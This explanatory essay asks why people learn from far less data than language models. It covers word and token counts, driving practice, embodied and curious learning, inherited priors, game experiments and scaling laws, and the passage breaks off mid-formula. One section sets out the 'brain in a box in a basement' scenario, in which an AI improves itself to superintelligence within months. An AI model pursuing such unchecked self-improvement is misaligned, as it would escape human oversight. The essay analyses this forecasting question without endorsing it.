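# Do experience, curiosity and sleep explain how efficiently people learn, and would a brain-like AI have to learn as slowly?

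## The data gap between people and machines, and why it bears on a sudden jump in AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous amounts of writing. People learn language from far fewer examples, and they also need fewer to learn driving and games. Researchers disagree about why. Some think the brain has a better way of learning than any existing machine. Others think people learn from better experience, because they act on the world with a body, follow their curiosity, start with easy things in childhood, and go over the day again in their sleep. The disagreement matters for forecasts of AI because the case for one scenario, in which a machine goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within months, depends partly on the belief that the brain's way of learning is better.

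### Words against tokens

Nobody has recorded every word a person hears, so estimates of the human total rely on samples. Michael C. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, uses a rough upper limit of a million words of speech a month around a child, or about 200 million by age 20. A keen reader adds some ten million words a year, and Frank's upper limit for a literate 20-year-old is 400 million. In homes with little talk, a child may hear only 100,000 words a month, or roughly 30 million by age 20 without reading. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes 2,000 words an hour and also gets about 200 million by adulthood. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million for a college-aged person. The usual figure of 100 to 200 million words is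 a reasonable middle estimate, though the highest figure here is more than ten times the lowest.

Developers count a model's training text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many companies keep their totals secret, but makers of open models, which anyone can download, often publish them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained the larger of two models on 33 trillion tokens. *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports 28.5 trillion. Xiaomi reports 48 trillion for MiMo-V2.5, which takes images and sound as well as text. At the low end, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion.

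Dividing tokens by words gives these ratios:

| Words a person has met | *Motif 3*, 12.5 trillion tokens | *DeepSeek-V4*, 33 trillion | Xiaomi, 48 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million (keen reader, age 20) | 31,000 | 83,000 | 120,000 |
| 200 million (talkative home, age 20) | 63,000 | 165,000 | 240,000 |
| 100 million (typical estimate, age 12) | 125,000 | 330,000 | 480,000 |
| 30 million (little talk, no reading, age 20) | 420,000 | 1.1 million | 1.6 million |

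Patel's estimate of "close to a million fold" is near the top of this range, and he assumes that the most advanced models train on up to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If an English word is about one and a third tokens, counting in words lowers every ratio by a quarter, and the smallest becomes 23,000. Motif's developers let a single token span several words, so their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other token schemes they compared. None of these adjustments comes close to closing the gap. Counting what a child sees, hears and touches would change the ratios far more than any choice of token.

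People often read such ratios as measurements of sample efficiency, which means how little data or interaction a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A child who can use a new word after hearing it twice is more sample-efficient, for that word, than one who needs to hear it twenty times. But the table does not compare learners at the same level of skill. A language model ends up with passable knowledge of law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no person has, while many people can do things that it cannot. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, which argues that most of the gap disappears on closer examination, points out that even the models of 2022 predicted the next token better than people do. Some of those trillions of tokens therefore went toward a breadth that no human learner acquires.

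Breadth may not account for the whole gap. Patel argues that it persists when an already trained model learns one more skill. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want, while an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. His evidence is the job listings and revenues of the firms that supply this material. These show how much data AI companies buy, which may be more than a model needs, because well-funded companies competing with each other have little reason to find the minimum.

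Compute efficiency measures how little calculation a learner needs to reach a given level. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* lists it separately from data efficiency, and a learner can be good at one and poor at the other. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain's algorithms, illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. He imagines that it needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules and could simulate the rest internally. It would then look very data-efficient, but it would still have to compute 40 million games.

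### Learning to drive

In Patel's example, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice; in the LessWrong essay, the figure is 30. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 to 900 miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, which it equates to over 300 human lifetimes of driving. By these figures, Waymo's system has had 300,000 to 450,000 times as much practice as the teenager.

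Those miles are a poor measure of how much practice the cars needed, however, because the cars drove them in service, when they could already drive alone. When Waymo (2023) passed its first million driverless miles, it reported a more useful total of tens of millions of miles on public roads over a decade and tens of billions in simulation. If the road total is taken as 20 million miles, the ratio drops to between 22,000 and 33,000. Adding 20 billion simulated miles raises it above 20 million. The cars and the learners also reach different levels of skill. Twenty hours of practice produces a beginner, whereas by Waymo's own analysis its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

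The deeper objection is that the teenager has already lived for 16 years. By the first lesson, he or she can judge distance and speed, can follow spoken instructions, and knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. All of this is part of the learner's prior, which is what a learner assumes about the world before starting a task, whether those assumptions were inherited or learned earlier. For example, someone who opens an unfamiliar video game and assumes that ladders are for climbing is using a prior. Part of the teenager's prior is a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including after an action. With it, a new driver who has never skidded can still expect the car to slide if it brakes hard on ice. The LessWrong essay therefore describes the 30 hours as fine-tuning, a short last stage of training, after a first stage that took nearly two decades.

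Patel replies that even with the 16 years included, the teenager has used at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. Whether that holds depends on which miles one counts. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day come to about 93,000 hours. Waymo's driverless miles, again at 30 miles an hour, come to nine million hours, or about a hundred times as much. The essay reports that Tesla's customers have driven ten billion miles under its supervised driving software, which comes to about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours and is inside Patel's range. But the 20 million road miles from Waymo's early years come to only seven times those hours. Most of a childhood has nothing to do with roads, so an hour of it teaches less about driving than an hour in traffic, which counts in the teenager's favour. Still, including childhood can cut the ratio from tens of thousands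 to single figures, so the ratio is weak evidence about the brain's methods.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of practice with a fleet's records, and proposes a stricter comparison. The machine would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He says no general-purpose learning algorithm known today would become a human-level driver this way. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because this would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

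A learning algorithm is the rule by which a learner changes itself in response to data. It is separate from the data and from what the learner starts with. Today's neural networks mostly use one family of rules, which slightly adjust each of the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the last error. The same rule can produce a system that translates or one that writes programs, depending on the text used to train it. Byrnes's test is meant to hold the data equal, so that only the rule and whatever the brain inherits can explain a difference.

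The essay's author thinks an existing method might come closer than Byrnes allows. The author sees about a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of it could learn to drive as well as a person from some two years of varied real driving, though the network would be far too big for the computer in a car. Two years is much shorter than a childhood but hundreds of times longer than 30 hours. Nobody has run either experiment, so Byrnes's claim rests for now on the absence of such a machine. That absence is reasonable evidence about today's algorithms but weaker evidence about what they could do at a larger size.

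### From the gap to a sudden jump

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario, nicknamed "brain in a box in a basement", that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, did much to popularize. In it, a small team builds a system that uses very little computing power and improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. Here, a sudden jump means a change of that kind, from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within months or less, caused by running a new kind of AI on existing computers.

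1. The human brain reaches adult competence from little data and with a modest amount of calculation.
2. Existing AI systems need far more data to get as far. The brain must therefore use a much better learning algorithm, which people could discover and write as software.
3. The brain's own calculation sets an upper limit on the computing power such software would need, and the world's data centres already hold far more than that.
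4. Once somebody finds the algorithm, it can run at once on those machines, and ability could leap before anyone has time to adjust.

The third step does not depend on the data gap. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Byrnes argues directly that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what a machine of human-level ability would need. Elsewhere he guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough, even to train such a machine from scratch. He says he bases this less on sample efficiency than on estimates of how much the brain calculates. Showing that the data gap is an illusion would therefore weaken the second step but not that estimate. Conversely, the brain's ability to learn from little data does not by itself show that an imitation would need little computing power, because a system may learn a lot from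 each example by calculating for longer over it.

The gap also doesn't indicate when a jump might come. Yarrow Bouchard, whom the LessWrong essay cites, takes the same gap as a sign that AGI is not near, because nobody knows how to close it. Byrnes sees no contradiction between this and his own view that current methods lack something fundamental. An algorithm could stay undiscovered for a long time and still have abrupt effects when someone finds it.

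The appeal to experience bears on this argument at two points. One is the second step, where it offers another explanation for why people need so little data. If they learn efficiently because they choose what to attend to, test their guesses by handling things, and replay the day's events during sleep, then the efficiency may come from the experience and what the brain later does with it. The gap would then no longer show that a far better learning algorithm exists. Engineers might close it gradually with better data and training routines, which would give more warning than a single discovery.

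The objection to the fourth step is about time. Even if the brain has a superb algorithm and someone has copied it, a fresh copy would know as little as a newborn, and a person takes some twenty years to become a competent adult. What matters for a sudden jump is wall-clock time, the real time that passes while training runs. Subjective time is the amount of experience a learner has lived through, measured by how long it would take at human speed. The two are nearly the same for a person but can differ enormously for a machine. AlphaStar, a program that mastered the strategy game StarCraft II, trained for 44 days, and by the LessWrong essay's calculation its various learners played about 13,300 years of games among themselves in that time. A game can run as fast as the hardware permits, but faster hardware doesn't speed up a conversation with a person or the growth of a crop. If a brain-like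 AI, meaning one that uses the same learning principles as the human brain, had to learn chiefly from events that can't be sped up, its education might take years however fast its chips were. Byrnes estimates that it would take much less time.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose bodily practice and curiosity fully explain why people learn efficiently. A company might still give an ordinary learning algorithm a simulated body in a simulated house, run the simulation a thousand times faster than real life, and have an experienced learner within weeks. The data gap would have come from experience, but a brain-like education would still be quick. Now suppose human efficiency comes entirely from the brain's algorithm, which needs only a few hundred well-chosen encounters to master a trade. If each encounter means waiting a week to see how a repair holds or how a customer responds,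 and each depends on the result of the last, a machine with the same algorithm would have to wait as long as a human apprentice.

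## The view that experience, not a better algorithm, makes people efficient learners

The proposal to teach a machine as one teaches a child is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in a written conversation. He thought a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He calculated that sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day, might fill that storage in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He suggested that it would be quicker to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it.

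Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If he was right, programmers could write the mechanism fairly easily, and most of what an adult knows would come from teaching and other experience. As a first approximation, he assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. But even a small mechanism can be hard to find, and Turing expected the first child machines to learn poorly. Experimenters would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter can look for the cause of a weakness.

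He thought a pupil could learn without legs or eyes. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He worried more about how much information each exchange could carry. If a teacher gives only rewards and punishments, their number roughly limits how much information the pupil receives, so a child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows to learn it.

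Later writers gave the body and the child's own choices a much larger role. The weak version of their view is that experience partly explains why people need so little data. The strong version is that experience is nearly the whole reason, so an ordinary learning algorithm, such as the one behind today's neural networks, would do as well as a person if it had the same experience. The difference matters for the argument about a sudden jump because only the strong version can explain the data gap without a much better algorithm.

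### How experience could save data

A moment of a child's life carries more information than a line of text. A child who hears the word "ball" may also see the ball, feel its weight and watch it roll away, and can use each of these signals to check the others. Linda Smith and Michael Gasser, in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (2005), draw six lessons from babies for building intelligent machines: use many senses, develop in stages, rely on the physical world, explore, learn from other people, and learn a language. They point out that when a baby turns an apple over, what the hand feels changes at the same time as what the eye sees, so the baby can learn to predict one from the other without a teacher.

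Smith and two colleagues tested this with buckets. Nine-month-olds who see a toy inside a transparent box usually reach straight for it and hit the box's wall, even when the box has an opening on one side. They do better with an opaque box. The researchers gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with at home, and told the parents only to leave them in the toy box. At nine months, the babies with transparent buckets quickly found the opening in the transparent box, while the others failed as babies that age usually do. A few weeks of play was enough to teach the first group what a solid transparent surface looks like. The experiment varied the babies' experience but not the kind of learner, so it doesn't show how much a different kind of learner would have learned from the same buckets.

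The physical world also makes words easier for a child to learn. In another experiment that Smith and Gasser describe, a toddler plays with one object on the right of a table and another on the left. The experimenter clears the table, draws the child's attention to the empty right side and says a new word, "dax". The child takes "dax" to mean the object that used to be there. This requires only that two things can't be in the same place, not that the child has a theory of what the speaker intended. Parents also link words to physical events. One parent, demonstrating a toy tape measure, stretched out the word "pull" for as long as the tape was coming out.

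Choosing what to learn next can save far more data than adding signals. Suppose a machine switches on at one of 1,000 marks on a dial. A person who tests the middle mark, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on, will find the point in ten tries. Somebody who sees the marks tested in random order needs about 670 of them on average, because they must see both the last mark where the machine stays off and the first where it turns on. Babies are much less methodical, but they act on the world and notice what happens. If an experimenter ties a three-month-old's ankles to a mobile with a ribbon, the baby learns within minutes that kicking moves it, and kicks more.

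*Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which children build their knowledge of language from what they hear. *Brains over Bots* (2025), a summary from Rowland's employer, the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes children who crawl towards new toys, put things in their mouths and point at whatever interests them, and so keep creating new opportunities to learn. A child who points at a dog may well hear the word "dog" while looking at one, which is a much better example than the same word in a conversation between adults across the room.

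The psychologist Alison Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, explains why children are freer to explore than adults. Trying a new restaurant instead of returning to a reliable one risks a bad meal, but you learn something. Exploring is generally more useful early, when a learner knows little and has plenty of time to use the results. Human children can explore for an unusually long time because adults feed and protect them. Even in foraging societies, they can't support themselves until at least 15, whereas chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about seven.

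Gopnik and her colleagues gave preschoolers and adults a set of blocks to place on a machine. Some blocks earned a reward and others caused a loss. The rule involved two features, so black striped blocks might cause a loss while white striped blocks and black spotted ones earned a reward. After one loss, the adults tended to conclude that, say, all black blocks were bad, so they avoided them and never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. The preschoolers kept trying everything, including blocks that caused losses, and learned the rule. The result shows that exploration can reveal a rule that cautious learners miss, but because the preschoolers tried more blocks, it doesn't show that they learned from less data.

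Growing up also puts experience in a useful order. Babies look and listen for months before they can reach for things, and they reach before they crawl. Smith and Gasser argue that each stage prepares the next. Their best evidence is about words. Children understand their first word at about 10 months, and for at least six months after they first speak they add new words slowly, apparently needing to hear each one in many situations. Between 18 and 20 months, most speed up to four to nine new words a day, and one example of each is often enough. Smith and Gasser think the slow early words make this possible. A child who has learned "ball" and "cup" can notice that each name goes with a shape, and later that names for solid manufactured objects generally go with shapes. The child can then tell from a single example what else a new object's name covers.

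Experimenters have sped up children's vocabulary growth by teaching them such regularities, and simulated neural networks have also formed the generalization and then learned words faster. This is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm can become more sample-efficient because of what it learned earlier. Smith and Gasser also cite networks that failed when they got all their training data at once but succeeded when the easy examples came first. Children get similar help with the order, from bodies that develop in stages and from adults who simplify their speech, which is a reply to critics who called ordering the examples cheating.

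Finally, children may use each experience more than once. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* (Zhao, Duan and Cai, 2025) describes three ways this could happen: the sight of a ball can bring the word to mind when nobody has said it, children talk to themselves aloud and silently, and the brain replays the day's language during sleep. As an illustration, the 100 million words a child hears by age 12 might then be equivalent to 300 million. Even if that figure is right, it only lowers the ratio of *Motif 3*'s 12.5 trillion tokens to the child's words from 125,000 to about 42,000. Replay also takes time and computation, so it can improve sample efficiency without improving compute efficiency.

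Still, the savings would multiply if they were independent. If richer signals, choice, order and repetition each cut the need for data by a factor of 19, together they would account for the whole factor of 125,000. Their independence is doubtful, though, since a child who chooses what to look at also chooses the order in which she sees it. None of these papers gives a measured factor for any of the four.

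### Who holds the strong version

Frank offers three explanations for human efficiency, which he says are compatible, and only two of them concern experience. A child sees, hears and touches a wealth of things, and also takes part in conversations. The third explanation is that evolution may have supplied some knowledge of objects and other people, or a pattern of brain connections that quickly leads to such knowledge. A learner without that inheritance might learn much less from the same childhood experience.

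The weak version better fits what Rowland and her co-authors have written and said, though they sometimes sound closer to the strong one. Rowland told the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics that children master language so quickly because they learn by exploring. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Westermann likewise credits the child's active role in a rich social and physical world. But the institute's summary attributes the advantage to how children learn from information, which could also describe a better algorithm. The keywords of *Constructing language* include "language-ready brain" as well as "active learning" and "multimodal environment". Rowland also suggests that AI researchers may need to redesign their machines "from the ground up", which would be unnecessary if the existing algorithms only needed better data.

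Gopnik credits children with "particularly powerful kinds of learning" that go well beyond simple association, and one of her experiments counts against the strong version of this view. She and her colleagues showed children and adults a machine that lit up only when certain blocks were on it together. Both groups then saw an ambiguous pattern with new blocks and had to make the machine work. The children were much better at choosing the right combination. Everyone had seen the same demonstration, so differences in what they saw during the experiment cannot explain the result. Gopnik's explanation is that children search more widely among possible rules, while adults rely more on what they already believe.

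Smith and Gasser come nearer to the strong version. They write that a suitable system "only needs to be set in motion" to discover its tasks and their solutions. But the system must have connections that relate each sense to the others, and they describe the order in which the senses develop as something evolution has tuned differently in different species. Turing's blank notebook is also close to the strong version, except that he expected a long search for the right child machine.

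Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, may look like the clearest supporters of this view. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and they think AI will make its next large gains by learning from the consequences of its own actions. Their agents would learn continuously over months or years and plan with a world model. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as exam marks, rather than from a human judge's opinion of an answer, which many current systems rely on. They think today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a strong enough foundation for this.

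But Silver and Sutton want superhuman ability, and they propose to get it by generating enormous amounts of data. Their example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more. Their argument is that experience can supply plenty of data, which doesn't explain how people learn from so little. They also call for new methods of exploring and of building world models.

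None of these authors defends the strong version of this view outright, and it is harder to state than it looks. Engineers can give a learner rich signals in a helpful order without changing its algorithm. But a learner that chooses its own data needs a way to judge what is worth finding out, and one that replays its memories needs a way to select them. If these methods are hard to invent, the brain has something engineers lack, even if its rule for learning from each example is ordinary.

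### Three predictions

If the strong version is true, an ordinary algorithm given a child's experience should come close to the child's ability. Researchers have begun testing this with video from cameras on children's heads. A good result would be strong evidence for the view, but a poor one would be harder to interpret, because the video shows what the child chose to look at and the network can't choose for itself. Text alone is an even weaker test. Frank discusses BabyLM, a contest to train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, and worries that even the best design might fail without coherent conversation about the here and now. He also wants children and models to take the same tests, since children usually get simple tasks with plenty of help while models get complicated reasoning problems.

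If the strong version is right, people who miss much of this experience should also learn much worse. Deafblind people provide the most obvious evidence. But Smith and Gasser note that blind children use their remaining senses to develop spatial concepts comparable to those of other children. Supporters of the strong version therefore have to say in advance how much of a loss other senses can make up for. Otherwise, any result would fit their view. Poor learning would not prove them right, because even an excellent algorithm needs something to learn from. Good learning from very little experience would be more informative, and it would count against them.

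Researchers can withhold language from a model to see how that affects its learning, which would be unethical to do to a child. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited* describes language models trained on altered versions of text resembling what children hear. Comparing the models shows which clues to a verb's meaning language models can use, though children may use different ones.

The remaining prediction is that machines with rich senses, curiosity, well-ordered training and replay should close most of the gap with people. Experiments on curiosity and replay can compare the same algorithm with and without each addition. Halving the data a machine needs would be a great success for a company, but it would only lower a machine-to-human data ratio of 125,000 to 62,500. To bring that ratio below ten, the additions together would have to cut data needs more than 12,500-fold at the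 same level of skill.

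## The rival views: a better learning algorithm, or inherited structure and a larger brain

Byrnes thinks people need so little data because the brain runs a better learning algorithm than any machine does. He places that algorithm mainly in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks the units all learn in more or less the same way and start with random connections, so the part that later handles speech starts with no information about speech. He treats the cortex as proof that a much better learning algorithm exists, although nobody yet knows how it works.

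He expects the algorithm to be fairly simple for two reasons. First, the instructions for building a brain have to fit inside the human genome, which is small. Second, human brains evolved little after the split from chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and space rockets, which have little to do with survival on the African savannah. A brain full of special-purpose tricks would be unlikely to manage that. People can also take on new jobs without being redesigned. For example, someone steering an unfamiliar robot by remote control improves rapidly within a few hours.

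Byrnes uses "algorithm" to mean more than the rule that adjusts the connections. In early 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that language models get most of their ability from imitation, after training on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data. He thinks the brain gets its ability from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner uses a world model to try out actions in imagination and learns which ones earn rewards.

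Byrnes's driving test, a simulated childhood followed by 30 hours in a car, follows from this view. An engineer might answer that a known algorithm could already pass, but the resulting network would be too big for a car or cost too much to train. Byrnes rejects both answers, though he doesn't give his reasons. If a known algorithm passed the test on an enormous computer, that would refute his claim about known algorithms but not his guess that human-level AI needs little computing power, which rests mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does.

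### What fits in a genome

Even if every known algorithm fails the driving test, a better algorithm may not be why people learn more efficiently, because they also start with whatever evolution built in. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this inheritance can't be anything like a trained network. A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and those of the largest models fill terabytes. Patel puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, but the true figure is smaller, because three billion base pairs at two bits each come to 0.75 gigabytes. Patel also estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times what the genome can hold.

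Patel concludes that evolution found something more like good settings for a training run, along with the goals of learning, and that people acquire the equivalent of parameters during their lives. Byrnes uses a similar analogy in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, comparing the genome to a program's code.

This is a good argument against the idea that people inherit a trained brain, connection by connection, but a weaker one against inherited knowledge in general, because a short program can contain a powerful assumption. For example, "things that look alike behave alike" is only six words long, but a learner that starts with that assumption doesn't have to test every object separately.

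Patel points out that even a trained model needs a great deal of data for each further skill, which would be true however much evolution had supplied. If the trillions of tokens in a model's first training only made up for its lack of what evolution gave people, the trained model should learn its next skill from as little data as an educated person does. But a student may try a textbook problem once or twice, while a common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, and works only if the model already has some chance of succeeding. In robotics, companies have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but their systems still can't do complex, open-ended jobs.

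Trained models do learn some things quickly, however. Samuel Knoche points out in his LessWrong essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that a leading model will often pick up a new notation from one example, and can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. The model learns these things as it reads, without any change to its parameters, whereas Patel is counting what it takes to train a skill in permanently. How efficiently a model learns its next skill therefore depends on how much of that skill it can get from reading. So far, control of a robot's hand is much harder to learn this way than a notation.

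### Many causes instead of one

Knoche thinks the gap has several causes, and that how much each one matters depends on what is being compared. The largest ratios come from comparing an adult who has been learning for years with a network that starts with random parameters. The brain is also much larger than today's networks, and it probably uses model-based reinforcement learning, which AI companies have hardly applied to language models. Evolution gave people useful built-in rewards, such as curiosity. Developers have also had little reason to use text sparingly, because it has been plentiful.

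Knoche doubts that the brain has a much better rule for adjusting its connections than neural networks do. Neural networks use backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers to measure how much each parameter contributed to it. The brain almost certainly does something else, but the substitutes neuroscientists have proposed are designed for slow, noisy cells that communicate mainly with their neighbours, and none has matched backpropagation at large scale on modern chips. Computer scientists have also spent over a decade trying to improve on Adam, a standard method for deciding how much to change each parameter, and made only moderate gains.

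That evidence concerns only the adjustment rule, while Byrnes's candidate is the larger system of rewards, world model and planning. Knoche and Byrnes disagree less about this system than the title of Knoche's essay suggests. Knoche concedes that researchers still lack some ideas, especially about how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new situations. He expects those ideas to resemble existing ones, while Byrnes expects a different kind of AI.

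They disagree most about how much computation better sample efficiency will require. Knoche expects that once developers have used up the easy improvements, further gains will come mostly from using more computation. One of his examples is an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to turn one document into another on a related theme and then added its output to the training text. This produced up to about 60 per cent of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given, but generating the added documents took more computation.

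Another of his examples, by contrast, saved both data and calculation. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on about 160 million tokens that recorded changing patterns on a grid, where each pattern followed a hidden rule. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and did better than one that had started with ten times as much web text. The patterns contained no facts about the world, so the model must have gained something more general, perhaps a tendency to look for a rule and apply it. Still, a factor of 1.6 is small compared with a ratio of 100,000. Knoche thinks that training a human-level AI would take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best gaming graphics card, whereas Byrnes guesses that one such card would be enough.

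### Playing without the usual clues

If people learn quickly because of what they already assume, they should slow down when those assumptions stop helping. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They redrew the game to remove one kind of clue at a time, but kept its layout and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, without being told the goal.

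| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of the key, door, dangers and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures in the empty space, which hide where the figure can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the enemies and fire for the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
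| Textures in the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks plus many decoys, which hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No visual clues about objects, their meaning, their use or their similarity | 20 | 40 |

The most useful assumptions were very general ones. Hiding what a key or a spike meant slowed people less than hiding which things were objects. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 did. When the researchers hid all these clues together, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

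To check whether the harder versions were simply more confusing to look at, for a machine as well as for a person, the researchers gave a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity. Hiding the objects, their meanings or their uses made no significant difference to how long the program took. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network already treats similar patterns in different places alike. The program had no other assumptions about the game to lose, so the results support the researchers' explanation that people slowed down because they lost theirs.

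Priors probably explain only part of people's lead over the program, though. In a simple game that both could finish, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. When new textures removed many of the clues, people needed 6,500 key presses, so the program's 4 million was still about 600 times as many. In the larger game, hiding all the clues about objects made people 11 times slower. If they had slowed down that much in the simple game, the program would still have needed about 120 times as many key presses.

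Both comparisons have limits. Even in the hardest version in the table, people knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left, and that games have goals. Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about three minutes, so these assumptions matter too. When the researchers combined reversed gravity and scrambled controls with the hidden clues, they could barely finish the game themselves, even after hundreds of plays of an earlier version. The program is old, and later ones such as EfficientZero need far less play. To find out how much of the lead remains, a modern program and a group of people would have to play the same fully disguised game.

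Strong assumptions can also mislead people. In one small game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, all 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The adults in Gopnik's experiment made a similar mistake when they stopped trying black blocks.

### A machine that starts with human assumptions

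In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried the reverse experiment by giving a machine some of the assumptions people bring to games. Their program, EMPA, is built to assume that the world contains kinds of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, that some objects chase or avoid others, and that things happen when objects touch. It generates possible sets of rules for a new game, each written as a short program, and keeps the set that best explains what it has observed. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet observed touching. It plans its moves by simulating the game under the rules it has kept.

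The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours varied from person to person, so players could not recognise a key, for example, by its appearance. The researchers scored efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how few steps it took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the games. DDQN, a well-known program that learns by trial and error without a world model, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA and the median human player finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and never finished the rest.

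Byrnes objects that this result isn't evidence about deep learning, the kind of AI that uses large neural networks, because EMPA isn't a deep-learning system. He is right that the experiment doesn't show that a neural network could acquire these assumptions or use them as well as EMPA does. But another reader of Knoche's essay replied that the result is still relevant to the brain. If a program can match people by using known methods and the right assumptions, people's speed in these games is no evidence that the brain uses an unknown algorithm.

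The reply is persuasive for these games, with two qualifications. First, EMPA had an advantage over the people, because it received a list of objects and their positions and wrote its guesses in the same language that the designers had used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues say they don't know whether the approach would work if that language matched the games less closely. Second, EMPA's assumptions about objects saved data only in combination with purposeful exploration and planning. This favours Byrnes, who thinks the brain is good at planning with a world model. When the researchers replaced EMPA's purposeful exploration with mostly random moves, it kept its assumptions about objects but failed about as often as DDQN. Weakening its planning also made it fail on more games.

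EMPA also weakens Patel's argument from the genome. Its rules for what happens when two objects touch use only 14 basic effects, such as destroying, pushing or picking something up. With ten kinds of object, these effects and EMPA's other building blocks can describe more than 10^37 different games. A description of the building blocks would be short enough to fit easily in a genome, and they are clearly not a trained network.

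### How much data a bigger brain could save

The brain's size might explain some of the gap without any special algorithm or inherited knowledge, because larger networks generally need less data to reach the same level of performance. Knoche puts the human brain at about 150 trillion synapses and cites a rumour that Claude Mythos, one of the largest language models, has about 10 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 times larger. Knoche argues that an AI company has limited computing power, which it must divide between a larger network and more data. Evolution was limited to the little data that fits in a lifetime, but it could add synapses more easily.

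A formula from 2022 shows how much this could save. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. They measured each model's loss, which is lower the better it predicts the next token, and described the results like this:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset are. A/N^a is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited data. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from their results.

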